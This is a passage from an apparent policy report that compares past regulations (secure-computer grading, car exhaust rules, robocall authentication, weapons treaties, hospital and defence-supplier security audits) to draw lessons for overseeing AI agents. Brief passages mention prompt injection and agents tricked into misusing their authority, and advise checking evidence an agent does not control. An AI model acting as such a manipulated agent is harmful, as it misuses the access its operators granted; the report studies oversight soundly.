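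All this made evaluation slower and costlier than companies had hoped. A grade applied only to the version the team had examined, so some companies went through the process again for the next one. The criteria were also becoming outdated because, as Schaefer notes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, the grades were explicitly for standalone computers, and by the late 1980s offices were connecting theirs to networks.

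By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached a B2 rating or higher. Three products had reached B1, and companies had completed 12 evaluations at C2. Demand for more secure systems was low. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system that year because too few customers wanted it, and IBM stopped selling a B2 version of its PC operating system Xenix and gave it away.

The government then tried to create demand for a lower grade. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the security center promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner's yearly totals show 30 completed evaluations at all grades by the end of 1992, then 5 in 1993, 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. By 1998 the total was 76, including 32 at C2, 28 at B1 and 15 at B2 or above. These totals count some products several times because companies submitted new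 versions.

Lipner concludes that the initiative worked. Most companies had their standard operating system evaluated, so agencies could hardly avoid buying an evaluated one. But the busiest year for evaluations came two years after the deadline, and the C2 mandate required very little invention, since add-ons with most of its features were already on sale in 1982. Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added those features without the mandate. The higher grades did require invention, but no comparable mandate covered them, and hardly anyone bought the resulting products.

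Even a stronger mandate might not have made mandatory security succeed. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a military email system based on it and found it almost unusable. The rules prevented necessary work when applied strictly, so designers had to exempt certain trusted programs, and each exemption weakened the guarantee. Commercial customers did not want the controls either. As of 2014, Lipner could find only one surviving product from the upper grades.

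Several things ended the scheme. The American evaluations were open only to American companies, other countries set up their own, and companies that sold abroad had to be evaluated twice. In 1999 an international system, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book. It kept the heavy documentation at first. But in the late 1990s a new industry of researchers looking for flaws in commercial software showed that evaluated products withstood attack no better than others. In 2014 the American branch of the Common Criteria announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test specific features instead.

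### Car exhausts

American rules on car exhausts in the 1960s mostly followed the technology that carmakers already had. According to a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare, independent firms had developed devices to clean exhaust gases, but the carmakers announced that they could meet California's standard by modifying their engines, and the independent firms left the business. In 1967 John Gardner, a member of the US cabinet, told Congress that such rules had failed to advance the technology.

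In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, Congress set the rule before the technology was ready. Cars from the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than 1970 models. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due in 1976. Companies faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car sold in violation, far more than most cars cost. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, from the trade association for makers of emission controls, says lawmakers knew that the necessary technology did not yet exist.

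The act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for one year if carmakers were unable to meet them. To decide, the agency had to work out what was technically possible, and the people who knew most about it worked for the companies asking for more time. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* also describes an "information vacuum" left by a legal settlement that had barred the carmakers since 1969 from sharing research on emission controls with one another. Between 1972 and 1975 the EPA carried out its own technical assessments and held a series of hearings.

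Carmakers used the catalytic converter to meet the 1975 emissions standards. Exhaust passes through a chamber coated with metals such as platinum, which make carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, and most petrol at the time contained lead, so a second rule was needed for fuel suppliers. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the EPA's requirement for unleaded petrol in new cars with converters to 1974. These cars also had a narrow fuel inlet that would not take the wider nozzle of a leaded pump. The inlet was a simple form of technical enforcement, though drivers could get round it with a funnel.

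In 1973 the EPA granted the one-year suspension and set weaker interim limits, which the industry met. Almost every carmaker fitted converters to its 1975 models, but the cars did not yet meet the limits in the 1970 act. Congress and the EPA then postponed the final limits several more times. In 1977 Congress set deadlines of 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and relaxed the final limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. Most carmakers met the final limits with a three-way converter, which treats all three pollutants at once.

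The enforcement lag was therefore about five years for the first working mechanism and about eleven years for the full requirement, which by then was weaker for one pollutant. This is still a success for technology forcing, because a device that no car had in 1970 was standard equipment within five years. But the mandate did not clean the air on schedule, and most American cities still violated federal air quality standards in the summer of 1977, partly because millions of older cars remained on the road.

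*Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) examines how the threat in the 1970 amendments led carmakers, who had resisted for years, to adopt the new controls. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares the amendments with a 1969 government demand for airbags. The same companies faced both mandates at almost the same time. The exhaust rules produced converters by 1975, but airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. Gerard and Lave argue that how a regulator implements such a mandate strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads.

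Several features of the exhaust rules probably helped:

- Officials could measure the result by running a car on rollers and collecting its exhaust.
- A company could not sell a model until it had passed.
- Outside suppliers stood to make a great deal of money from a working converter.
- The interim limits kept up the pressure. The EPA did not have to choose between closing the car industry and letting it off completely.

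The suspension clause could have reduced that pressure, but a carmaker that held back could not be sure its competitors would fail too. If even one had produced a clean car, the case for a suspension would have been much weaker.

### Why the results differed

| | Steamboat boilers | Secure computers | Car exhausts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could officials measure the result? | Yes, with a pressure test | They could check features, but not resistance to attack | Yes, in grams per mile |
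| Penalty | Loss of licence, fines, prison | Loss of government sales | No sales, or up to $10,000 per car |
| Firms | Many small owners | Several large computer companies | A few very large carmakers |
| Underlying science | Causes in dispute, but a good test available | A theory, but few usable systems | Chemistry understood, but no durable device |
| Lag | 14 years until the law required the test | About ten years for basic features; the higher grades never became common | 5 years for a first device, 11 for the final limits |

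The explanation that best fits these cases is that regulators succeeded where they could test what they cared about, such as whether a boiler would hold or how much a car emitted. Orange Book evaluators wanted to know whether a computer would resist an attacker. They had no direct test for that, so they checked features and documents, and products with good grades were as easy to attack as the rest. Among rules for AI agents, a spending ceiling resembles a boiler's pressure limit, while resistance to prompt injection is closer to what the Orange Book tried to grade.

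Harsh penalties were not enough. The 1838 act threatened careless crews with ten years' hard labour but had no measurable effect. Congress's main addition in 1852 was a way to find bad boilers before they killed anyone. The Orange Book's only sanction was the loss of government orders, and Lipner thinks the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products.

The number of firms seems to matter less than one might expect. The 1852 act worked even though about a thousand steamboats, most of them owned by one to four people each, should be harder to supervise than four carmakers. It worked because every passenger boat needed a licence, and owners had to bring the boat to an inspector to get one.

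The state of the science affected what kind of rule could succeed. Inspectors could test a boiler's strength without knowing why boilers exploded. Carmakers had to turn known chemistry into a device that would survive years of heat and vibration, which is difficult but the sort of problem that money can solve. The designers of mandatory security faced a conflict between protecting secrets and letting people work that a deadline would not have removed.

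Three cases cannot show how often mandates succeed, especially when they are well known partly because they were large and dramatic. All three are American. Measurability, penalties, industry structure and science all varied at once across the cases, so the cases cannot show how much each factor contributed. The choice of example also matters a great deal. The car industry would have been an example of failure if the case had been airbags instead of exhausts.

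## Case histories of rules whose breach was hard to detect

Breaches of some rules are much easier to hide than breaches of the rules for steamboats and cars. A steamboat owner had to bring the boat to an inspector, and a carmaker could not sell a model until it had passed a test. But a scam caller can display a false phone number, and a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. Officials who police unwanted calls or banned weapons often cannot tell whether anyone has broken the rules, or who did.

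### The Do Not Call Registry

In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of phone numbers that telemarketers generally may not call. Telemarketers must check their own lists against it and remove any matches. The registry doesn't block calls, so it depends on most companies obeying and on officials tracing those that don't.

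At first this worked well. By early 2004 the registry held about 60 million numbers, and 92% of registered people in a Harris Interactive poll that January said they were getting fewer telemarketing calls. The FTC's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004), a report to Congress, explains why. Most telemarketers were law-abiding businesses that cared about their reputations, and the FTC could easily find the others. Phone companies charged the caller for each call, so their billing systems kept a reliable record of the number it came from. The companies also told FTC staff that only the most sophisticated telemarketers could falsify caller ID without a carrier's help.

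Internet calling made calls cheaper and their origin easier to hide. It let scammers make an unprecedented number of calls at little expense, according to Mondaq's *Registry a shield against unprecedented flood of illegal calls*, which summarises the FTC's 2017 report on the registry. Orrick's *FTC says robocall violations top consumers’ do-not-call complaints* (2022) reports that the FTC linked the rise in illegal calls to technology that makes "spoofing", or faking the caller ID, easier. Many of the calls are robocalls, which play a recorded or artificial voice, and a large share of the illegal ones come from abroad.

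Congress had already banned spoofing with intent to defraud, in a law signed in December 2010. But a fine is little use against someone officials can't find. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports that the government collected none of the robocall penalties imposed in 2023. The phone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has to refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department, which actively pursued two of the nine cases it received between January 2018 and November 2023.

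Whether the problem has since improved depends on the measure. The FTC received more than 5 million Do Not Call complaints in fiscal 2021 and, according to a later FTC report, about 2.6 million in fiscal 2025. The agency credits its lawsuits, including those against internet phone companies that carried illegal calls. But Gephardt (2026), in *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines*, points out that complaints are not a survey of calls, and people may have stopped complaining. Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025), in *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, use estimates from YouMail, a company that sells call blocking. By these estimates, scam and telemarketing robocalls averaged 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, up from 2.14 billion in 2024 and slightly above the 2019 average.

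### How a phone company signs a call

The industry's remedy for spoofing is STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for attaching a digital signature to a call. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to STI-GA (2026), the body that governs the scheme, the industry established it in 2018. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes how it works:

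1. A phone company obtains a token from the scheme's administrator and presents it to one of 11 approved issuers, which gives the company a certificate for its key. Certificates expire, so the company has to keep showing that it is still authorised.
2. When a customer makes a call, the company chooses one of three levels. Level A means that it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. Level B means that it knows the customer but not the customer's right to the number. Level C means that it knows neither, only where the call entered its network.
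3. The company's software signs a short record containing the caller's number and the level, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, with the location of the public key.
4. Any companies along the route pass the record on.
5. The recipient's phone company uses the public key to check the record. It can then connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

Level A is an attestation, an organisation's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. The signature shows which company made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. STIR/SHAKEN is therefore a form of verification, and the recipient's phone company decides whether to use the result to block a call.

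The TRACED Act, signed in December 2019, raised the penalties for illegal robocalls and required the FCC to make phone companies adopt the scheme on internet-based networks. The first companies had to comply in 2021. Each company must also state in an FCC database whether it has installed the technology completely, partly or not at all.

The STIR/SHAKEN call-signing scheme already existed when Congress mandated it. But the ban on deceptive caller ID spoofing dates from 2010, about eight years before the scheme, and more than fifteen years after the ban the scheme is still only partly in use. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share the company had recorded. TransNexus sells call-signing software, and its figures cover calls to its own customers, so the national share may differ.

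One reason for the gap is old equipment. The signature travels only over internet-based networks, so a call that crosses an older line can lose it. Smalley, in *AI robocall scams rise as small carriers lag on anti-spoofing rules*, reports data from the network company TNS showing that larger phone companies sign 85% of the time and smaller ones 20%. TNS blames the cost of new infrastructure. Some companies may also deliberately send calls over older lines to remove their own signatures, a suspicion TransNexus raises in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025).

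The statements in the FCC's database are unreliable as well. Murray and colleagues found that 44% of the 9,242 companies listed in September 2025 reported complete installation, down from 47% a year earlier. Two of the large companies they checked, Breezeline and Vyve, changed their reports from "complete" to none, saying they did not control the necessary network equipment. Murray and colleagues suspect that a new $10,000 penalty for false filings contributed to the change. If they are right, some of the 2024 reports of complete installation were false.

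### Why signed calls can still be scams

Robocallers can rent real numbers instead of faking them. In December 2025, the FCC (2025) said they were getting around its authentication rules through internet phone companies with access to real numbers. A phone company can truthfully give such a call level A, which means that the customer has the right to use the number. Other companies may give level A without checking. The FCC cites evidence that 89.4% of calls from the ten companies generating the most robocalls had level A. In August 2026, TransNexus put the figure at 71% for its own list of ten.

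The levels still carry some information. In the same TransNexus data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with level A and 7.8% of calls with level C. Phone companies can use that difference as one signal among several, but they would miss many robocalls if they trusted every call with level A.

Phone companies also have a conflict of interest. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that carriers earn money from the volume of traffic, not its integrity. In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter conditions for level A and detailed checks on the companies a carrier accepts calls from. Removing the worst carriers might greatly reduce illegal calls, since ZipDX, a conferencing company that tracks robocalls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed.

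The FCC can already disconnect a company by forbidding all others to carry its calls. This is closer to technical enforcement, because the calls then fail whatever the caller intends. The FCC disconnected 1,203 companies in one day in August 2025, though for deficient filings rather than proven robocalls. In November 2026 it also voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

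The number of robocalls remains high. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) counts legal calls, such as appointment reminders, as well as scams. *How You Can Stop Illegal Robocalls*, from AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, gives 4.3 billion for July. These totals show that authentication has not ended the problem, but they do not show that it has failed, because nobody knows how many calls there would have been without it.

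### The email registry that the FTC advised against

In December 2003 Congress asked the FTC to plan a similar registry for email. The agency interviewed more than 80 people, ordered seven large internet providers to supply data on spam, and hired three computer scientists. In June 2004 it advised against the registry, at least until there was a way to establish where an email came from.

Email had no equivalent of the phone company's billing record. Its delivery protocol requires an accurate address only for the recipient, and spammers often sent messages through other people's hijacked computers. One internet provider collected 45 million spam messages in 2003 and could link only 2.6 million to a person. It gathered enough evidence to sue or warn 91 senders, and spent an average of 133 hours identifying each one. In telemarketing fraud cases, by contrast, FTC staff could often identify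 the culprit with at most one legal demand for information.

The FTC also thought that a registry could increase spam, because marketers would need a way to check which addresses to avoid, and spammers could use it to learn which addresses were real. Several companies proposed storing each address as a hash, a code that is easy to compute from the address but very hard to turn back into it. Edward Felten, one of the computer scientists, pointed out that a spammer could still guess millions of addresses, compute their hashes and see which ones were on the list. Another idea was to plant secret addresses in the registry and watch for messages to them, but this might reveal a stolen list only after the theft.

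The FTC therefore proposed that industry develop authentication first. If no single standard emerged, the government could require one, then check whether spam was still a serious problem before considering a registry. The FTC and the National Institute of Standards and Technology held a summit on authentication that November. The United States never created the registry, but industry developed several ways to authenticate email, including, later, DMARC.

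No one can know whether an email registry would have failed as the FTC predicted. The history of the phone registry supports the FTC's reasoning, since illegal calls multiplied once callers became hard to trace. But calls also became much cheaper at the same time, and that alone could have increased the number of illegal calls.

### A test ban limited to what governments could check

Governments faced the same difficulty with four weapons treaties. None of the treaties could physically stop a country from building or testing a weapon, so negotiators argued mainly about how to verify compliance.

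| Treaty | In force | How others can check | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 1963 | Each country's own instruments | Underground tests stay legal |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 1975 | No inspectorate; complaints to the UN Security Council | Secret programmes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 1997 | Declarations and international inspections | Undeclared weapons |
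| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Not in force | A global monitoring network | Very small or muffled explosions |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect most such tests from outside the other's territory, for example by collecting radioactive dust. The treaty did not ban underground tests, which release little or no dust. Seismologists could not then reliably distinguish the shock waves of an underground test from those of a small earthquake.

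The American government wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. By early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year, while the Soviet government, which regarded inspection as a cover for spying, offered two or three. The negotiators broke the deadlock by leaving underground tests out of the test ban. Weapons designers on both sides also wanted to keep testing, so verification wasn't the only obstacle. Testing continued underground, where about three quarters of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place.

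Enforcement did not lag behind the rule in the usual way here, because the governments limited the rule to what they could already check. As a result, testing weapons remained legal in the place where it was most useful.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of an entire class of weapon, but created no inspectors to check compliance. A country that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

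Negotiators accepted this partly because inspection looked impractical. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a small sample can become a large stock within weeks. The treaty allows biological agents for peaceful purposes, so inspectors would have to judge why a laboratory had them, like the auditor in the example of the doctor and the X-ray. The Soviet government also opposed intrusive inspections. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, after advisers judged them to be of little military use, so the United States seemed to lose little by accepting an imperfect treaty.

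The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible.

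A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Researchers later showed that most victims of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. American and British experts visited several civilian sites in the early 1990s but never gained access to the main military ones.

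From 1995 the treaty's members negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and could expose companies' trade secrets and American research on defences. Many other governments, including European allies, thought imperfect checks were better than none. Because the talks worked by consensus, they could not continue without the United States.

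Both sides had a reasonable case. Regular visits might well have made a programme as large as Biopreparat harder to hide, but they would probably have missed a small laboratory whose staff had time to clean up. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to consider compliance and verification again.

Chemical weapons are easier to inspect because an army needs tonnes of them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare their stocks and factories. International inspectors check the declarations, watch the destruction of the weapons and visit ordinary chemical plants. By July 2023 the members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

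Inspectors can measure the chemical weapons a government declares far more easily than they can find those it leaves out. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but investigators from the organisation that oversees the convention later blamed Syria's air force for chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. The convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

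### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

For the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the technical means of detecting a breach came before the rule was in force. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, but takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, India has not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

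The treaty's monitoring network works anyway. About 300 of its 337 planned stations and laboratories are in operation. Some stations record tremors, some record sound waves in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. A data centre in Vienna combines the results and sends them to governments. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than one kiloton and took place before the network was complete.

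Governments could build the test-ban treaty's monitoring network before the treaty took effect, because a station in a willing country does not need the consent of the country it is monitoring. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. Building the network could also do little to bring the ban into effect. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, when much of the network was unfinished, partly over doubts about verification and partly because senators feared that American weapons might become unreliable without tests. Better detection could address only the doubts about verification.

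### Where treaties are a poor comparison

A treaty binds only countries that agree to it, and no higher authority can make a powerful country admit inspectors. Companies have less power to refuse scrutiny. A regulator can demand their records, a court can fine them, and a customer can make an audit a condition of the contract. Secrecy is also harder for a company than it was for the Soviet government, which controlled the press and could close whole cities to outsiders. A company's banks and suppliers keep their own records of its business, and its employees can resign and talk to a journalist.

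The Biological Weapons Convention's failure to stop the Soviet programme is weak evidence about company standards, because a company that misuses an agent has fewer ways to conceal it than the Soviet Union had. These four treaties also provide little evidence about how long technical enforcement takes, because none of them had any.

Some of these difficulties also apply to AI agents. An auditor who checks a company's list of agents faces the same problem as the inspectors in Syria, because the company may have left some off. To protect trade secrets, companies may also resist outside checks, as the American negotiators did on their behalf in 2001.

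### Agents with borrowed or shared identities

An agent often works through an employee's account, or shares a password or digital key with other agents. If ten agents use the same account, an investigator who finds a bad payment may be unable to tell which agent made it, or whether a person did. The company then lacks the kind of trail that phone bills once gave the FTC. Giving each agent its own identity would restore that trail, and standards bodies are now working on how to do so.

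Signed calls suggest that verifying an agent's identity won't be enough on its own. A robocaller with a rented number can have a valid signature, just as an agent tricked into misusing its authority (a "confused deputy") can have a valid key. A seller that vouches for its own agents also has a motive to be generous, as phone companies do when they earn money from each call. A penalty for false statements may help, judging by the companies that changed their filings after the FCC introduced one.

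Identifying information can also be lost in transit. A call may lose its signature on an older line, and an agent's request may lose its origin when it passes through an old program that records every action under one general account. The FCC's proposal would require thousands of phone companies to refuse unsigned calls that arrive over internet-based networks. A single firm can do the equivalent much sooner on its own systems by making its payment program reject any request that doesn't identify the agent behind it.

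The monitoring network for nuclear tests also suggests collecting evidence that the suspect does not control. For the invoice agent, that means comparing the bank's records with the supplier's deliveries instead of relying on the agent's log.

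## Statistical studies and audits of security compliance

Thousands of companies work under the same security rules, and many must disclose when they lose data. Researchers can therefore compare far more cases than the handful available in studies of treaties. Much of this research covers American hospitals, partly because an industry database lists the security products each hospital has installed. Federal law requires hospitals to protect patient records but doesn't name particular products. Each hospital decides which measures are reasonable, so the law is largely a management-based rule of the kind Coglianese and Lazer described.

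### Hospitals that bought more security

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tracked about 80% of US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They counted how many types of security technology each hospital used, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners, and weighted each type equally. The outcome was whether the hospital had a publicly reported data breach in a given year. They found 938 breaches.

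Angst and colleagues expected hospitals with more security technologies to have fewer breaches, but found that they had more. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach. A hospital may buy more security because it has more data worth stealing, and one with an intrusion detector may notice break-ins that others miss, so the result doesn't mean that security technologies cause breaches. Hospitals may also buy security after a breach, but the result barely changed when the researchers compared one year's technology with a later year's breaches.

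The researchers' own explanation was that some hospitals adopt technology for show, an example of decoupling. They called this symbolic adoption, as opposed to substantive adoption, in which a hospital builds the technology into its daily work. They couldn't measure either directly, so they used a statistical model that divided hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the nine years. It levelled off after 2006 in the first group and climbed steeply in the second. Hospitals in the second group tended to be older, smaller, and for-profit or religious, to belong to smaller chains, and to adopt new technology more slowly. The researchers labelled this group symbolic adopters because sociological theory had led them to expect symbolic adoption from such hospitals. They had also expected it from teaching hospitals, but most of those fell into the first group.

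By 2013, among hospitals with an average amount of security technology, the model-estimated yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters than for substantive adopters. Only about 2% of all hospitals had a breach that year, so the symbolic group must have been small.

The "symbolic" label is the weak point, because a hospital could use every product diligently and still be placed in that group. The model formed the groups from their breach records, so one group would be expected to have more breaches. Small, old hospitals may have had less money or older computers.

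The estimates for security technology also fit the explanation poorly. In the symbolic group, each additional technology had no clear association with breaches in 2005, but the odds of a breach associated with it rose by about 6% a year. In the substantive group, each additional technology was associated with 46% higher odds in 2005, and this did not change significantly afterwards. Projected to 2013, the estimates imply 43% higher odds in the symbolic group and 72% higher odds in the substantive group. Both figures are uncertain, but they don't indicate that extra security was working better for the substantive adopters by then.

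The results may also depend on how Angst and colleagues counted breaches. When a hospital chain had a breach, they counted it for every hospital in the chain, reasoning that most chains share a patient index. Their yearly total rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007, perhaps because a few large chains had breaches in 2006. An earlier study that did not count this way found 234 hospitals with breaches between 2005 and 2010, while Angst and colleagues found 515. Their study is good evidence that the number of security products is a poor measure of security, but much weaker evidence that pretence is the reason.

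### Voluntary and required investment

Kwon and Johnson (2014) made the earlier count in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*. They asked whether security works better when a hospital buys it before a breach rather than after, and whether legal pressure changes the effect. Johnson gives the sample as 2,386 hospitals over five years in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*

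In one version of their analysis, Kwon and Johnson measured investment by its estimated cost. Each unit of investment before a breach was associated with a 4% lower rate of security failures, while investment after a breach had no clear association with the rate. For hospitals under legal pressure, the 4% figure fell to about 1%. Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investment improves security more than required investment, perhaps because a hospital trying to satisfy a rule pays less attention to its own risks.

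In the same analysis, the law itself was associated with a 79% lower failure rate, so the previous result does not necessarily mean that the law did harm. The 79% figure applies to a hospital with no security investment, and the advantage shrinks as investment grows. Both results would make sense if a law mainly helps hospitals that would otherwise do very little. States with such laws may also differ from other states in ways the study did not measure.

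Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, found a similar pattern among 243 hospitals. Compliance significantly improved security in hospitals with immature security operations and had no effect in those with mature ones. The study measured compliance as the hospitals themselves perceived it, so the result does not show what an outside inspector would have found.

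A study of hospitals also tested attestation fairly directly. The government rewarded hospitals for using electronic patient records if they attested that they met a set of "meaningful use" standards, which included protecting the data. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that attested to the first stage of the standards with similar hospitals that did not. They compared how breaches changed in each group and found that the results depended on the type of breach.

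| Type of breach | Soon after attestation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| From outside the hospital | Fewer | No further improvement |
| Accidental, from inside | More | Fewer |
| Malicious, from inside | No link | No link |

Matching makes this comparison more convincing than a simple correlation, though hospitals that chose to attest may still have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches of Patient Information?* (2019) reports that adopting electronic records roughly tripled the risk of a breach, so a hospital that adopted them to attest could have had more breaches even if the security standards helped.

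The most favourable result concerns health information exchanges, networks through which hospitals share patient records. *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, a study by Wattal and his colleagues of more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015, found that joining an exchange cut the likelihood of a breach by 35%. Hospitals that joined also installed more security applications, and the reduction was larger in states with security laws for exchanges. The effect of those laws is hard to separate from that of belonging to a network whose members depend on one another's security.

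Together, the hospital studies do not support the idea that compliance is only for show. But they can't establish what hospitals would have done without any rule, because federal security rules covered all of them.

### Certificates and breaches

The evidence on ISO/IEC 27001, the management-system standard for information security, is more limited. An outside auditor grants the certificate after checking how a firm manages its security risks. ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to AI. For the invoice agent, an audit could confirm that the firm had considered fraudulent payments and chosen a safeguard, but someone would still have to send a $9,000 test invoice to find out whether it worked.

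PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* uses the claim in its title to argue for certification. PECB has a commercial interest in certification, and the claim is weaker evidence than it sounds. By PECB's figures, only about 24,000 companies worldwide held the certificate in 2014. If one large company in 50 was certified, a list of 20 large companies chosen at random would include no certified company about two times in three.

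The most direct comparison of certified and uncertified organisations is a student thesis by Pandey, who examined 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. He identified access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas of the standard most relevant to preventing breaches. Because he selected cases by breach, his study cannot show how often certified firms avoid breaches. Measuring that would require following certified firms and similar uncertified ones for several years and counting the breaches in both groups.

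A certificate doesn't guarantee security. *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance*, by Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev, points out that the credit agency Equifax was certified when attackers stole data on 147.9 million people in 2017. The standard required firms to monitor new vulnerabilities and respond to them, but Equifax's staff had failed to fix a known one. Its subsidiaries had relied on the certificate instead of properly reviewing security themselves. Neither this one failure nor PECB's list is enough to show whether certification works.

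Danylak and colleagues also ran an experiment on why employees follow a certificate's rules. They asked 437 people to imagine working for a certified cloud company and varied what participants read about the consequences of breaking the rules. A greater perceived security threat made people more afraid, and fear made them more willing to comply. The threat of losing customers made them less willing. Managers may therefore get worse compliance if they present a certificate as a way to please customers, but the experiment only measured what people intended to do in an imaginary job.

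Investors seem to value ISO 27001 certification. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value of the firm* examined 111 certification announcements and found that share prices rose more than expected afterwards. Investors may have expected better security, or more sales to customers who ask for a certificate. Meyer and Rowan's theory would also predict the rise, whether or not security improved.

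### Defence suppliers who vouched for themselves

Auditors can check directly whether an organisation does what it has promised, while statistical studies usually have to infer it. The US Defense Department shares technical drawings and other sensitive but unclassified information with tens of thousands of suppliers. A contract rule gave them until 31 December 2017 to meet 110 security requirements from NIST. Suppliers accepted the requirements when they signed their contracts, and the department did not routinely check whether they complied. A supplier that fell short could write a plan to close the gaps later.

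In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported that the small group of suppliers it audited had not consistently met the requirements. Problems included missing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and unfixed known vulnerabilities. The department's contracting offices had no process for verifying compliance, and the department did not know how much of its information was held by suppliers.

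From November 2020, suppliers covered by the rule needed a recent security score on file with the government to win new contracts. Most could calculate it themselves. A supplier starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for most unmet requirements, so the score can fall as low as −203. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the correct score was −142. The company did not update its score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The case shows that a self-assessment can be far from the correct score, though one lawsuit can't show how accurately the typical supplier scores itself.

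The department's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Suppliers with only basic contract information still assess themselves. Most of those with more sensitive information need an assessment by an accredited outside firm every three years, and the government assesses suppliers on the most sensitive programmes. In its 2023 proposal, the department expected about 77,000 companies to need the outside assessment and about 4,000 to be allowed to assess themselves against the same 110 requirements.

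| Date | Step | Time since the 2017 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Inspector general reports failures | 1 year 7 months |
| November 2020 | Suppliers must file a score | 2 years 11 months |
| December 2024 | Rule establishing CMMC takes effect | Almost 7 years |
| November 2025 | New contracts start to require CMMC, mostly with self-assessment | 7 years 10 months |
| November 2026 | Scheduled start of widespread outside assessment | 8 years 10 months |
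| November 2028 | Scheduled inclusion in all relevant contracts | 10 years 10 months |

On this schedule, outside assessment arrived almost nine years after the deadline. This is a lag in verification. Many of the requirements could be enforced technically from the start, because multi-factor authentication and encryption were on sale well before 2017.

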